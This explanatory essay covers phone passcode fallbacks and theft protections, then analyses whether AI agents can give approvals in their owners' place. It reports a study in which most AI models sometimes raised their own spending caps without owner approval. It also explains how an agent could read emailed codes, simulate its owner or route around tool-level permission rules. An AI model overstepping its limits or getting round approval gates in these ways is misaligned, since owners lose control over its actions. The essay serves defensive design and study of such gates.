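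Sometimes the biometric is weaker than the passcode. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to make a false match with a twin or a similar-looking sibling, and recommends a passcode for anyone worried about this. Cherapau and colleagues mention a boy who in December 2014 unlocked his sleeping father's iPhone with his father's thumb, which a passcode he didn't know would have prevented. The sensor matched the thumb correctly, so the 1 in 50,000 false-match rate doesn't cover this kind of incident.

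The owner also knows the passcode, but for most gates that is not a weakness. If an owner with wet hands types her passcode to buy a train ticket, the gate has let the right person through, so this is not a false accept. Her use of the passcode is a breach only if whoever set up the gate wanted to restrain her or to prove that her finger was on the sensor.

A woman who spends too much on clothes late at night might ask her sister to enrol the only fingerprint that a shopping app on her phone will accept. If the app also takes the phone's passcode, the gate won't stop her, the person it was meant to stop, because she knows the passcode. A hospital might ask nurses for a fingerprint before opening a drugs cabinet, so that it has a record of who was there. If the cabinet also accepts a nurse's PIN, an entry made with it shows only that somebody knew the PIN, even when the nurse typed it herself.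 If a gate exists to restrain an AI agent, an agent that can read its owner's password is in much the same position as the woman.

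## What changed when phones withdrew the passcode for some actions?

A thief who knew an iPhone's passcode could once take over the owner's Apple account as well as the phone. In 2024 Apple responded with Stolen Device Protection, a setting that makes the phone refuse the passcode for some actions when it is away from places its owner often visits. Google launched a similar Android setting, Identity Check, in early 2025.

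### How thieves used the passcode

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2023 that thieves were watching people type their passcodes in bars and other public places, then taking their phones. According to Fox Business' *Apple iPhone thieves using simple trick to take everything, report finds*, the passcode let them reset the password of the owner's Apple ID, the account that links a person's Apple devices and data. They could then remove the owner's other devices from the account and turn off Find My iPhone, so the owner could no longer track or remotely erase the phone.

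Some thieves went further and set up a recovery key, a code that Apple offers as extra protection for an account. They added the key after the theft to lock the owner out, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Using the iPhone Recovery Key to Lock Owners Out of Their iPhones* (2023). TechSpot's *Criminals are spying on iPhone users' passcodes and stealing their handsets* reports that Apple's policy was to refuse access to anyone who couldn't produce the key.

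Thieves could use the passwords saved on a phone to get at its owner's money. TechSpot mentions one victim who lost more than $10,000 from bank accounts. In other cases, thieves opened Apple credit cards in victims' names, using Social Security digits found in photos. One convicted thief told the *Journal* that he chatted to drunk people and copied their passcodes. He and his crew took up to $2 million, according to Notopoulos's *An iPhone Thief Stole Up to $2 Million*.

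The thief didn't have to break the phone's security, because the passcode satisfied every check protecting the account, including the checks on replacing the owner's other credentials. Joanna Stern, the *Journal* columnist who covered the thefts, suggested that Apple better protect account password changes, guard saved passwords with a stronger password, and offer more ways to recover an account.

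### Two levels of protection

Apple promised a remedy and, as TidBITS reported, delivered it in iOS 17.3. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* lists the main actions that the feature restricts when the phone is away from familiar locations such as home or work:

| What the phone requires | Actions |
|---|---|
| A face or finger, with no passcode option | Using saved passwords and passkeys; using payment cards saved in Safari; transferring Apple Cash; applying for an Apple Card; opening a locked app; turning off Lost Mode; erasing the phone; using it to set up another device; setting up or transferring an eSIM |
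| A face or finger, an hour's wait, then a face or finger again | Changing the Apple Account password; signing out of the account; changing its trusted devices, recovery key or recovery contact; adding or removing a face or finger; changing the passcode; resetting all settings; enrolling the phone in remote management by an organisation; turning off Stolen Device Protection |

Suppose a thief has taken a woman's phone and knows her passcode. He can unlock the phone, but using her saved passwords requires a scan of her face, with no passcode option. Changing her account password also requires a face scan before the one-hour wait can begin, so he normally can't change it.

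The one-hour wait matters if the thief gets one match, for example by holding the phone up to the owner's face during the robbery. In a statement on iPhone theft, Apple (2025) explained that the delay gives the owner time to turn on Lost Mode, which locks the phone remotely. She has more than an hour to do this, because the thief still needs a second match after the wait.

The owner of a stolen phone can turn on Lost Mode from Apple's website with only her account password. Apple doesn't ask for the usual two-factor code, since the stolen phone may be the device that would receive it. Turning Lost Mode off is harder because it requires her face or fingerprint.

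### Settings that could bring the passcode back

Apple had to restrict biometric enrolment as well as remove the passcode option for saved passwords. Otherwise, a thief who knew the passcode could have added their own fingerprint and used it to open the saved passwords.

Adding a finger requires a second match an hour after the first, although an ordinary thief can't provide even one. The risk of robbery would explain this, though Apple doesn't give it as the reason. If one match were enough, a robber who forced the owner to provide it could add his own finger and pass every later check himself for as long as he kept the phone. He would gain much more from that than from any other action. With the delay, he has to keep the owner with him for an hour or find her again.

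Changing the passcode is less directly dangerous, because a new passcode doesn't produce a biometric match. But an iPhone needs the passcode after a restart, so a thief who had changed it would then be the only person able to open the phone, even if the owner got it back. Removing the passcode would also stop Stolen Device Protection from working, because it needs one. These reasons, too, are inferences from how the phone works.

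Other delayed actions could undo the protection more directly, most obviously turning the feature off. Resetting all settings or handing control of the phone to an outside organisation might have a similar effect. The delay on recovery keys addresses the lockouts of 2023.

Owners could also change the account settings on Apple's website, so a thief who could reach them through a browser could have avoided the hour's wait on the phone. Apple now blocks everyone, including the owner, from making these changes on the web while the feature is on. Someone who signs in on a new device may also have to wait before changing them.

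### What the passcode still opens

The passcode works as before at familiar locations, unless the owner sets the extra requirements to apply "Always". Apple says that these locations typically include home, work and certain other places where the owner regularly uses the phone. Someone who knows the passcode may therefore still be able to use it there, such as a partner at home, or a thief in the owner's office or perhaps at a gym the owner visits every week.

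Apple doesn't explain the exception. It probably expects strangers to steal phones mainly in other places and wants owners whose face or fingerprint is no longer recognized to have somewhere they can still use the passcode. In effect, Apple has replaced the old fallback with a narrower one that requires both the passcode and the right location.

Restricting the passcode fallback can lock owners out of some actions on their own phones. In *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device*, a user reports that the phone repeatedly failed to recognise his home as a familiar location. The post also warns that people whose faces no longer match after surgery or an injury may have to erase and restore the phone to regain full access.

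Apple Pay purchases still accept the passcode everywhere. Apple gives no reason for this either, but it is probably because the harm is easier to limit. A card issuer can often reverse a fraudulent purchase, and Lost Mode suspends the cards. Apple Cash transfers are usually harder to recover, and they do require Face ID or Touch ID, which fits this explanation. Convenience probably matters too, since people often pay in a hurry or with gloves on.

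The passcode still unlocks the phone. A thief who knows it can search the owner's photos for her Social Security number, as thieves did in 2023, although he now needs her face to apply for an Apple Card with that number. She can lock individual apps to keep him out, but she has to choose which ones.

The remaining risk led one reader to ask the technology writer Glenn Fleishman whether Apple's Passwords app is a sensible place to keep everything, since a separate password manager can have its own password. In *Why Stolen Device Protection makes Passwords safer*, Fleishman (2026) replied that Stolen Device Protection deals with the danger for most people. But he thinks people at greater risk, such as journalists and protesters, shouldn't rely on an app that a compromised phone could open.

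A separate password, close to Stern's second suggestion, would have been another way to repair the fallback. It would work when Face ID failed and keep out a partner at home who knew only the passcode. But the owner would have to remember it, and someone could watch her type it.

### Which phones have it switched on

Stolen Device Protection helps only if it is on before the theft. For its first two years, owners had to turn it on in the settings.

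In February 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* reported this change in a test version of the software. *iOS 26.4* (2026), a post on the programmer Michael Tsai's blog, questioned whether the feature was really on by default. A screenshot showed a large "Turn On" button and a smaller "Not Now" option, which suggested that users were strongly encouraged to turn the feature on but still had to choose it.

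Apple released the final version on March 24, according to its *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026). In the comments on *iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026), another post on the blog, one reader said he got a screen he couldn't skip, with a notice that the feature was now on. The near-final test version had not done this. Another reader saw no such screen and found the feature still off.

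In April, MacRumors' *iOS 26.4.1 Includes These Two Changes for iPhones* (2026) and 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* both reported as fact that iOS 26.4 had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default for ordinary users, and that the next update, iOS 26.4.1, extended this to phones managed by employers.

Apple's own statements are less direct. *About iOS 26 Updates* doesn't mention the change, and the feature's support page says only that it "might be turned on by default". *Stolen Device Protection on iOS* (2026), an article by the consultancy Underside, summarises Apple's clearer notes for businesses as saying that installing or upgrading turns the feature on for users who meet the requirements. These include two-factor authentication, an enrolled face or finger, Find My, and a location setting called Significant Locations.

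The final release turned the feature on by default, but not for every iPhone. The feature's requirements may explain why it stayed off for some people.

### Identity Check on Android

Google's version initially covered a short list of system settings. According to Google's *Android enhances theft protection with Identity Check and expanded features*, the owner designates trusted places, and elsewhere the phone requires a biometric to change the PIN or the enrolled biometrics, turn off theft protection, or use passkeys. Google's announcements don't describe an hour's delay, so a robber who forced the owner to provide one biometric match might be able to add his own fingerprint immediately.

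The original list left out many apps. Android Authority's *Google is expanding a key anti-theft feature* (2025) explains that, even with Identity Check on, a thief who knew the PIN could still open any app whose developer allowed the PIN in the system's biometric prompt. Google changed the prompt so that it no longer accepts the PIN away from trusted places, even if the developer allows it.

This change reached users in late 2025. *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli et al., 2026) confirms that Identity Check now covers every feature and app that uses the biometric prompt, including banking apps and Google's password manager. In the banking example, the tester's PIN should now fail even in the app that accepts either a strong biometric or the screen-lock credential.

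Identity Check was still optional in these accounts, but Google turned on two other theft protections by default for new phones in Brazil. One locks the screen when the phone detects that it has been snatched, and the other lets the owner lock the phone from a browser.

Google also planned to bring the PIN back in one situation. Android Authority's *Android’s anti-theft protections will soon become less annoying thanks to your smartwatch* (2025) found text in a test version of Android that would let the owner use a biometric or the PIN anywhere if a Pixel Watch 3 or later was connected. The article argues that a thief is unlikely to take both the phone and the watch, and suggests that people who wear gloves and masks might otherwise turn Identity Check off.

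When the watch is nearby, the gate would accept either a biometric or the PIN. Only the check that the watch is nearby would then stop a thief who knows the PIN. A pickpocket in the same train carriage as the owner might be close enough to the watch to pass that check, unless the phone measures the distance precisely.

It isn't clear whether Google released this. Stanetsky and colleagues describe the extension to all apps but don't mention the watch.

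### Effects on theft, account takeover and lockouts

Nobody appears to have published figures on how much either feature reduced account takeovers or how often it locks out owners. Apple calls theft by someone who has learned the passcode a "much more rare threat" than ordinary theft, and Fleishman also thinks this is fairly uncommon, but neither gives a figure. The evidence on lockouts consists of individual complaints. MacRumors readers also predicted trouble with repairs and trade-ins, because an owner away from home may have to wait an hour to change a setting.

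Police figures from London show a fall in phone theft. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. From January to August 2026 there were 39,793, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

These figures can't show what Stolen Device Protection achieved. They count all stolen phones, whether or not the thief knew the passcode, and the decline began before Apple changed the default. During the same period the police made hundreds of arrests and pursued thieves with drones and electric bikes. Apple also blocked illicit software that let thieves reset stolen iPhones for resale, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*. Blocking that software could reduce theft even if account takeovers continued at the same rate.

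Thieves may also be changing their methods. The Metropolitan Police say early data shows that criminals increasingly contact victims after a theft, posing as trusted organisations or making threats to get passwords and account details. A biometric requirement on the phone does little to stop an owner from giving out a password that works elsewhere.

A better test would compare how often thieves take over accounts after stealing phones with the feature on and with it off. Apple's change of default would help because it turned the feature on for many people who hadn't chosen it and who were probably less cautious than those who had.

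### Finding everything the passcode could change

Apple lets iPhone owners choose which apps to lock against a thief. Google put its rule in Android's shared prompt, so it covers any app that uses the prompt, including future apps.

However, both companies had to find each setting that could restore the fallback individually, because they couldn't identify those settings from a shared prompt. Apple also had to look beyond the phone, at its website and newly added devices.

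## Can an AI agent give the approval in its owner's place?

Unlike a thief, an AI agent has the owner's permission to use her phone. She may have given it access to her files, browser and email so that it can book trips or pay invoices. Some of the codes and passwords that protect her accounts are also stored in those places, so they may do nothing to stop the agent even if they work well against strangers.

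A credential or an approval is *within the agent's reach* if the agent can read or operate it through its tools, the machine it runs on, or credentials stored on that machine. Reach depends on the set-up as well as the type of credential. For example, a code printed on a card in the owner's purse is out of reach until she photographs it and the photo syncs to a folder the agent can open.

### Approval codes in the owner's inbox

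Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the US dollar, offers wallets that AI agents can pay from. The owner can cap the agent's spending, and Circle emails her a one-time code to confirm any change to the cap. In tests with these wallets, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI models sometimes raised their own cap without the owner's approval.

The researchers told Circle in September 2026, and the company has since added the warning "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." It advises owners to enter the code themselves. In another version of its login instructions, apparently an older one, Circle described inbox access as something an owner might grant so that the agent could log in for her.

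Logging in to the wallet also takes an emailed code, so changing the cap requires two codes. The second adds little protection, because anyone who can read the inbox can read both.

Breckenridge and colleagues consider the warning sensible but object that it makes the owner responsible for keeping the agent out of her inbox. She may fail, because a browser already signed in to her email could give the agent access to the codes again. They would rather have services build gates that stay secure even when the agent can read her email.

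### What a secure approval has to guarantee

Their model has three parties: a person, the machine that runs her agent, and a service, such as a bank's server, that carries out the protected action. All messages between the person and the service pass through the machine. The researchers assume that the service is honest and the agent is hostile. The agent controls the machine completely and tries to make the service accept an action the person never approved.

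An approval protocol starts with enrolment, when the service obtains a value for checking later approvals. After that, each approval should give the service a proof that the person agreed to one particular message, such as "raise the daily cap to $50". The researchers require two properties:

- *Completeness.* If everyone follows the protocol, the agent doesn't interfere and the person approves the message, the service ends up with a valid proof.
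- *Approval-binding.* Whatever the agent does, it can't produce a valid proof for a message unless the person received a request for that message and approved it.

Without the completeness requirement, a gate that refused everything would count as secure. But completeness guarantees nothing when the agent interferes, because an agent that carries all the messages can always drop them. So under a secure protocol, a hostile agent can't approve an action for its owner, but it can prevent her from approving one.

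The researchers call a protocol with both properties *inalienable human-in-the-loop*, or I-HITL. The definition doesn't cover which actions need approval or whether the person reads a request before agreeing to it. It assumes that a separate service enforces the approval requirement. To protect files on the agent's own computer this way, someone would first have to set up such a service there and isolate it from the agent.

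### Why the agent's machine is not enough

No protocol has both properties if every message passes through the agent's machine. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this by having the agent simulate the person:

1. The agent runs the machine's normal software together with a simulated copy of the person.
2. During enrolment, the machine gives the copy everything that would have appeared on the person's screen, and treats the copy's responses as hers.
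3. The agent requests the action it is after and has the copy approve it.
4. The service receives exactly what it would have received if a real person had approved. By completeness, it has to accept.
5. The real person saw no request and approved nothing, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

To simulate its owner's approval, an agent only has to do what the protocol prescribes for someone who agrees, such as clicking "yes" or typing in a code from an email. It doesn't have to imitate the owner's character or guess her wishes.

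The argument would hold even if the person could do cryptography in her head, because the agent replaces her from enrolment onwards and the service would register the copy's key as hers. Breckenridge and colleagues adapted the argument from earlier work on people who use a compromised computer to reach a server. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, by Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, starts from the problem that people need technology to do strong cryptography, but that technology may itself be compromised.

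Assuming that the agent fully controls its machine is pessimistic. Many agents run with restricted permissions or in a sandbox, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that these defences often work. But if the approval passes only through the agent's machine, its security depends on those defences, and a better approval procedure on the same machine can't make up for their failure.

### What a secret PIN would change

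The proof also assumes that none of the parties knows anything in advance. Suppose the owner had agreed a PIN with her bank at a branch before she installed the agent. The simulated copy wouldn't know the PIN, so the bank could tell the copy from the owner and step 4 would fail.

A secret PIN protects the owner only until she uses it. To approve something through the agent's machine, she has to type the PIN there, and the agent can then read it and enter it again. A computer can avoid this problem by proving that it knows a secret without revealing it, but a person can't do that unaided.

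A printed sheet of one-time codes would prevent reuse. The agent could still show the owner one action and use her code for another, so the bank would have to print a different code for each action, such as one for a $50 cap and another for a $500 cap. This could work for a short menu of actions but not for payments of any amount to anyone. The bank would also have to get the sheet to her without the agent reading it, for example by handing it to her at a branch.

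Many owners start with such a secret, because they opened their accounts before they had an agent. In that respect the theorem assumes worse conditions than they face. But if an owner has saved the password in her browser, or typed it since she got the agent, the agent may already have access to it.

### When a trusted device is enough

The researchers' remedy is to add something outside the agent's control that can keep secrets and do cryptography. This could be a place, such as a bank branch, but it is usually a *trusted device*, hardware that lets a person see a request and approve it.

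Adding a device doesn't make the approval secure by itself, because the agent might impersonate the person to the device, or the device to the service. Whether it can do so depends on the channels between them. The model has four kinds:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge or alter messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | It can send its own |
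| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or drop messages on any of them. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a protocol with both properties exists if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. *Person and device.* Either the device can show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person can send the device something that the agent can't forge.
2. *Device and service.* Either the service can send the device something that the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

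If the first condition fails, the agent can intercept the device's requests and answer them as the person. If the second fails, the agent can simulate both the person and the device, and the service enrols a key the agent made.

When both conditions hold, a protocol can have the device sign approved messages with a key that only it has. During enrolment, the service must receive the matching public key. If the device can send messages that the agent can't forge, it sends the public key directly. Otherwise, the service sends the device a temporary secret key, which the device uses to sign its public key.

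The approval step depends on how the first condition is met. If the person can send the device something the agent can't forge, she sends the message she is approving, and the device signs it. If instead the device can show her something the agent can't read, it displays the message with a new random code. She types both into the agent's machine, which passes them to the device, and the device signs the message only if both match what it displayed.

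With that second method, a code typed on the agent's own machine can be safe because the agent sees it only after the owner has agreed, and it works only for that request. By contrast, the agent may be able to read an emailed code before she has decided.

### Which devices meet the conditions

Applying the theorem to real products involves examining the display, the input and the key. A display is trusted if the agent can't fake what appears on it, and private if the agent can't read it. An input is trusted if the agent can neither operate nor imitate it. A single button also needs a trusted display to count as unforgeable, because pressing it shows that the person agreed but not which request they agreed to.

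The service needs *attestation* that the key was created inside a genuine device. This is a signed statement traceable to the manufacturer or the maker of the operating system. *Weak* I-HITL holds only if the owner doesn't try to hand her approvals over to the agent. *Strong* I-HITL holds even if she does, and the protocol may satisfy it if she can't copy the key out of the device.

The classification of Breckenridge and colleagues comes out as follows:

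| Device or method | Display | Input | Key | I-HITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | Untrusted | Untrusted | None | No |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Untrusted | Untrusted | Shared secret that can be copied | No |
| Push approval (Duo Mobile, biometric required, fallbacks off) | Trusted | Trusted | Not attested | No |
| Security key with a button but no screen | None | Trusted | Attested, can't be copied | No |
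| Ledger Nano X, key derived from the recovery phrase | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, owner can copy it | Weak |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax, device's own key | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Trusted | Trusted | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |

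The table lists a method as having a property only if the service can confirm it. A code texted to an old phone in a drawer may be unreadable to any agent, but the service can't distinguish that phone from one whose messages an agent reads. A "no" therefore means that the service can't confirm the property, though some owners who use that method may still be safe.

A security key has no screen, so the owner has to rely on the agent's machine to describe what she is approving. It fails here even though it is one of the better ways to log in, with a physical button and an attested cryptographic key that nobody can copy out. An authenticator app has a screen, but it shows only a code, which would work for any action until it expires. The app generates its codes from a secret that usually appears on the computer as a QR code during set-up, and the agent may be able to read it there.

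Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. The two Ledger rows can describe the same hardware. Most wallet apps derive their keys from a recovery phrase, so the owner can recover her money if the device breaks. Anyone who can restore a key can also copy it to the agent's machine. The device has another key that never leaves it, but someone would have to write a special app to use it for approvals. The Talisman is a device with its own screen and keypad that banks and other organisations issue to their customers.

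Weak I-HITL is probably enough for an owner who sets up a gate to restrain her own agent, since she has little reason to give the agent her key. An employer who requires staff to approve an agent's payments can't rely on weak I-HITL, because an employee might find the requests tedious, hand the key to the agent, and blame the agent if a payment went wrong. Under strong I-HITL, the employee could still approve requests without reading them, but she couldn't plausibly claim that the agent had approved them for her.

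### Why a fingerprint counts and a tap does not

On an ordinary phone, the operating system receives each tap and passes it to an app. Phones also have accessibility services, which let software read the screen, tap buttons and enter text in other apps for people who can't do so themselves. Agents that operate phones commonly use the same services, so an agent could tap "approve" itself. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore treat that tap as untrusted.

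On Apple devices, the link between the fingerprint sensor and the Secure Enclave is encrypted, so software on the main processor can block a scan but can't fake one. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link for the iPhone's side button, which people double-press to confirm a payment with Face ID. The link is designed so that even software in full control of the operating system can't fake the press.

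Whether input from a button, sensor or screen can be trusted depends on which hardware receives it. The touchscreens on the Ledger Flex and Stax, for example, count as trusted because the device's secure chip controls them directly.

The researchers assume that the agent can't touch anything. An owner could build a machine to press the buttons for it, but she would then find it hard to claim that the agent had acted without her knowledge.

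Unlike a thief, an AI agent without a body has no finger to enroll, so even with the passcode it would need a person's help to add a fingerprint. The 1 in 50,000 chance that a stranger's finger matches is also irrelevant to it. But the agent might be able to type the passcode if the prompt accepts text entered by software, in which case a passcode fallback would help it about as much as it helps a thief.

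### What a phone can prove to a service

Countersign shows the owner the requested action on her phone. If she approves with a fingerprint or her face, a key in the phone's secure hardware signs the exact text on the screen, and the service checks the signature. The core of the app is only about 150 lines of code each on Android and iOS, because both already provide most of what it needs. The harder part is proving to the service that the app is genuine, the key is in secure hardware, and nobody can use the key without a biometric match.

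On Android, a bank could check a key's certificate and refuse to enrol the key if it accepts the screen-lock PIN. According to Android's *Key and ID attestation*, the certificate lists the restrictions on the key's use, including whether it requires authentication and of what type. It lists restrictions that hardware enforces separately from those that depend on software, so the bank could also check that hardware enforces the biometric requirement.

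Google also offers Play Integrity, a service that reports whether the app and the operating system are unmodified. Countersign requests a new report with every approval, but the report can miss an attack on the core of the operating system that happened after the phone last restarted.

The iPhone's equivalent is App Attest, which shows that a key belongs to a genuine copy of an app on genuine Apple hardware. A key created this way can't require a fingerprint or face, so Countersign creates a second key that does, and uses the attested key to sign the second key's public half. No certificate from the hardware confirms the biometric requirement, so the service has to trust that the app set it. Breckenridge and colleagues add that App Attest doesn't reveal whether someone has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). A compromise after enrolment could therefore go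 unnoticed.

Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains that App Attest now also reports an app's version and how it was distributed on iOS 27, which helps a service notice modified copies. The presentation warns that a compromised device could still pass. App Attest also became available on Macs with macOS 27, where the certificate shows whether two operating system protections are switched on. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks a service should make, which do not include a biometric requirement on either system.

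Neither phone can fully prove what the owner saw. The operating system draws the approval screen, so an attacker who controls the system could display one request and have the key sign another. Android's Protected Confirmation feature addressed this by having an isolated part of the processor draw the prompt and sign what it displayed. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

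### Fallbacks that suit a login

Duo Mobile is an app that companies use to send employees requests to approve or deny. It resembles Countersign, and it can require a fingerprint or face. But Duo also accepts codes generated in the app, texted codes and phone calls. Breckenridge and colleagues classified it with all three turned off, because if any were on, an agent could use that easier method instead of passing the fingerprint check.

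Even then, Duo fails their test because the service gets no proof of where the app's key was created, and the code that authorises a new phone appears on the computer, where an agent might read it. A service that trusted Duo to verify the key and report approvals honestly could do better, at least on Android.

Breckenridge and colleagues think that fallbacks such as texted codes and re-enrolment from a backup may be acceptable for logging in, because a company usually trusts its employee and wants her to be able to work after she loses her phone. They argue that the same fallbacks defeat the purpose of having her approve an agent's actions, because of the "either" rule from the earlier calculation. A texted code may add little risk from a stranger, who would have to intercept it, but an agent that handles the owner's messages may be able to read it every time.

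The screen-lock PIN would probably cause the same problem in Countersign. The owner would enter it on the touchscreen, where software may be able to enter it too, so the app could no longer treat the input as trusted. Countersign accepts only a biometric, and its first version has no way to recover a lost key.

### Tempo's fingerprint check on code reviews

Tempo, a company that is developing a blockchain for payments, already uses fingerprints to confirm approvals. Its programmers' AI agents can propose changes to its software, and a change to a protected project needs a review by an authorised person before it takes effect. An agent or a piece of malware on a reviewer's laptop might be able to use her account to submit that review. In *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows*, da Silva (2026) describes how Tempo requires a touch on the laptop's fingerprint sensor as well:

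1. The reviewer approves the change on GitHub, the website where Tempo keeps its code.
2. GitHub notifies Tempo's server, which checks that the review applies to the latest version of the change and sends a request to the reviewer's Mac.
3. The Mac shows a Touch ID prompt that names the project, the change and the version.
4. If she touches the sensor, a key in the Secure Enclave signs the decision, the time and an identifier for the request.
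5. The server checks the signature against the public key it has on record for her, and rejects requests that have expired or that somebody has already answered.
6. GitHub then allows the change to go ahead, provided the project's other rules are met.

The server allows each person only one open request at a time, so they don't confuse two prompts. Tempo also wanted the check to be quick, because people tend to bypass or disable security controls that slow them down.

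Tempo's key probably doesn't accept the Mac's password. According to da Silva, it requires Touch ID and uses *biometryCurrentSet*, the strictest of Apple's three main settings. If it used *userPresence*, the password would work, and an agent that had the password might be able to approve its own code.

A key that uses *biometryCurrentSet* may still accept the passcode. In the developer forum thread *SecAccessControlCreateWithFlags `.or` & `.and`*, a programmer reported combining that setting with the passcode using "or", and getting a passcode prompt after the biometric failed. Anyone auditing Tempo's system should therefore read the whole rule in the code and then try the password.

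A bigger uncertainty is how the server verifies that a key has this setting. Da Silva describes the server storing a public key at registration but mentions no attestation. A public key looks the same whether its private half is in a Secure Enclave or in an ordinary file. If an agent could register a new device under the reviewer's name, it could supply a key that doesn't require a fingerprint. Tempo may well guard registration in some other way. It could also now add App Attest on Macs with macOS 27, if its client is a type of app that Apple supports. It would then need a second key for the fingerprint, as Countersign does.

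The prompt also appears on the laptop that the agent may be using. Under the assumptions of Breckenridge and colleagues, an agent in full control of the laptop could change what the reviewer sees, so Tempo's check would not qualify as I-HITL. The check still looks like a large improvement against an agent that has the reviewer's GitHub account but can't tamper with the system. Such an agent could submit a review, but it would then have to wait for her fingerprint.

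### Who is there, and who agrees

An approval gate needs a person's agreement, which a biometric match alone can't establish. When an agent works in its owner's browser, its requests come from the right account, and the owner may even be sitting at the desk. Her fingerprint was correctly matched when she unlocked the laptop that morning, but she hasn't agreed to anything the agent does in the afternoon. Da Silva makes the same point about Tempo, where a correctly authenticated account doesn't show that an authorised person intended the action.

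Better identification doesn't stop an agent from giving the approval in its owner's place. The World app confirms that its user is a unique human, originally by scanning the iris. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the app still fails their test for approvals, because users usually confirm with a tap on the screen. The app can also match a live selfie, but the service can't verify that it did so.

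Conversely, a gate can establish agreement without identifying anyone. The I-HITL model contains only one person and assumes that enrolment has already linked her to her device. If an owner lent a Ledger device to a colleague, the colleague's button press would count as human approval. In Countersign, the fingerprint matters to the proof mainly because software can't supply it. It also helps to identify the owner, an extra benefit that is important for a hospital or a bank, which needs the right person to agree.

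Biometric checks and approval gates therefore need different tests. A tester checks a biometric system by having the wrong person use the sensor. For an approval gate, the tester should leave the owner's machine signed in with the agent running, have the owner refuse or ignore every approval request, and see whether the service ever treats any of them as approved.

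## Which actions can go ahead without reaching the approval prompt?

Even if an approval gate never lets a request through without the owner's consent, the agent may still be able to carry out a high-risk action without sending a request. A coding agent can run commands, write programs and use any keys it finds on the computer, so it often has several ways to do the same thing, and the gate may cover only some of them.

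### Three conditions for a complete check

Computer scientists studied this problem in the early 1970s, when people with no reason to trust each other began sharing large computers. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. The main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. A coding agent has much the same abilities, whether or not it is malicious.

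Anderson's panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The programs it checks can't tamper with it.
2. It checks every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these conditions to explain why a Honeywell system of the time was insecure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, which ran with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the checker would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

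In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the second condition *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance too, when designers may be tempted to suspend the rules. They also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result may still be used after the authority has been withdrawn. A standing permission for an agent has the same weakness.

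For an approval gate, the first condition means that the agent can't edit the file that lists which actions need approval. The second means that the agent has no tool, program or key that lets it take the protected action without going through the gate. The third depends on what the gate has to evaluate. A gate can be simple, like the 150-line core of Countersign, if it receives the request "delete database 7", but not if it has to determine whether an arbitrary program will delete a database.

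Saltzer and Schroeder explain that ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted route, because ordinary users don't try to take it. Somebody has to find it by reading the code, which is practical only if the code is short.

### Gates on tools and gates on resources

A gate can be placed at the tool or at the resource. A tool-level gate checks what the agent is about to do with one of its tools, such as running a command. A resource-level gate checks every request to the resource it protects, such as a file system or a bank's server, whichever tool sent it.

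Tool-level gates are popular because an owner can install one without the bank's help, and it can show her the agent's explanation along with the command. But a tool-level gate covers only the tools on its list. A resource-level gate doesn't need a list of tools, but the service has to provide the gate and may not be able to tell an agent's request from its owner's.

In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets scientists use coding agents to run large computations on shared research machines. Every job carries the user's own identity, so the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, can limit an agent to its user's privileges. By default, submitting a job also requires the user's approval, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

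The privileges are a resource-level control, but approval happens in the coding agent's own permission system. The scheduler receives the job under the same user's identity whether or not she approved it. Studio supports five coding agents, so its administrators have to keep five permission systems consistent. If the scheduler required approval, they would need only one approval check.

### What the rules of coding agents cover

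Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin divide a coding agent's settings into those that control what it can touch and those that control when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each, `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`. Claude Code's permission rules partly cover both, and its sandbox adds further limits.

In manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before running a shell command unless a rule allows the command or it belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands. The rules apply to the command's text. Claude Code splits a chain of commands and checks each part. It also shows the prompt if it can't fully interpret a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

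The same program can be run in many ways, and a rule written for one may not match another. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule to ask about or forbid a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". If asking is the default, the owner still gets a prompt for an unmatched command, but if she has allowed everything except a list of dangerous commands, it runs without a prompt.

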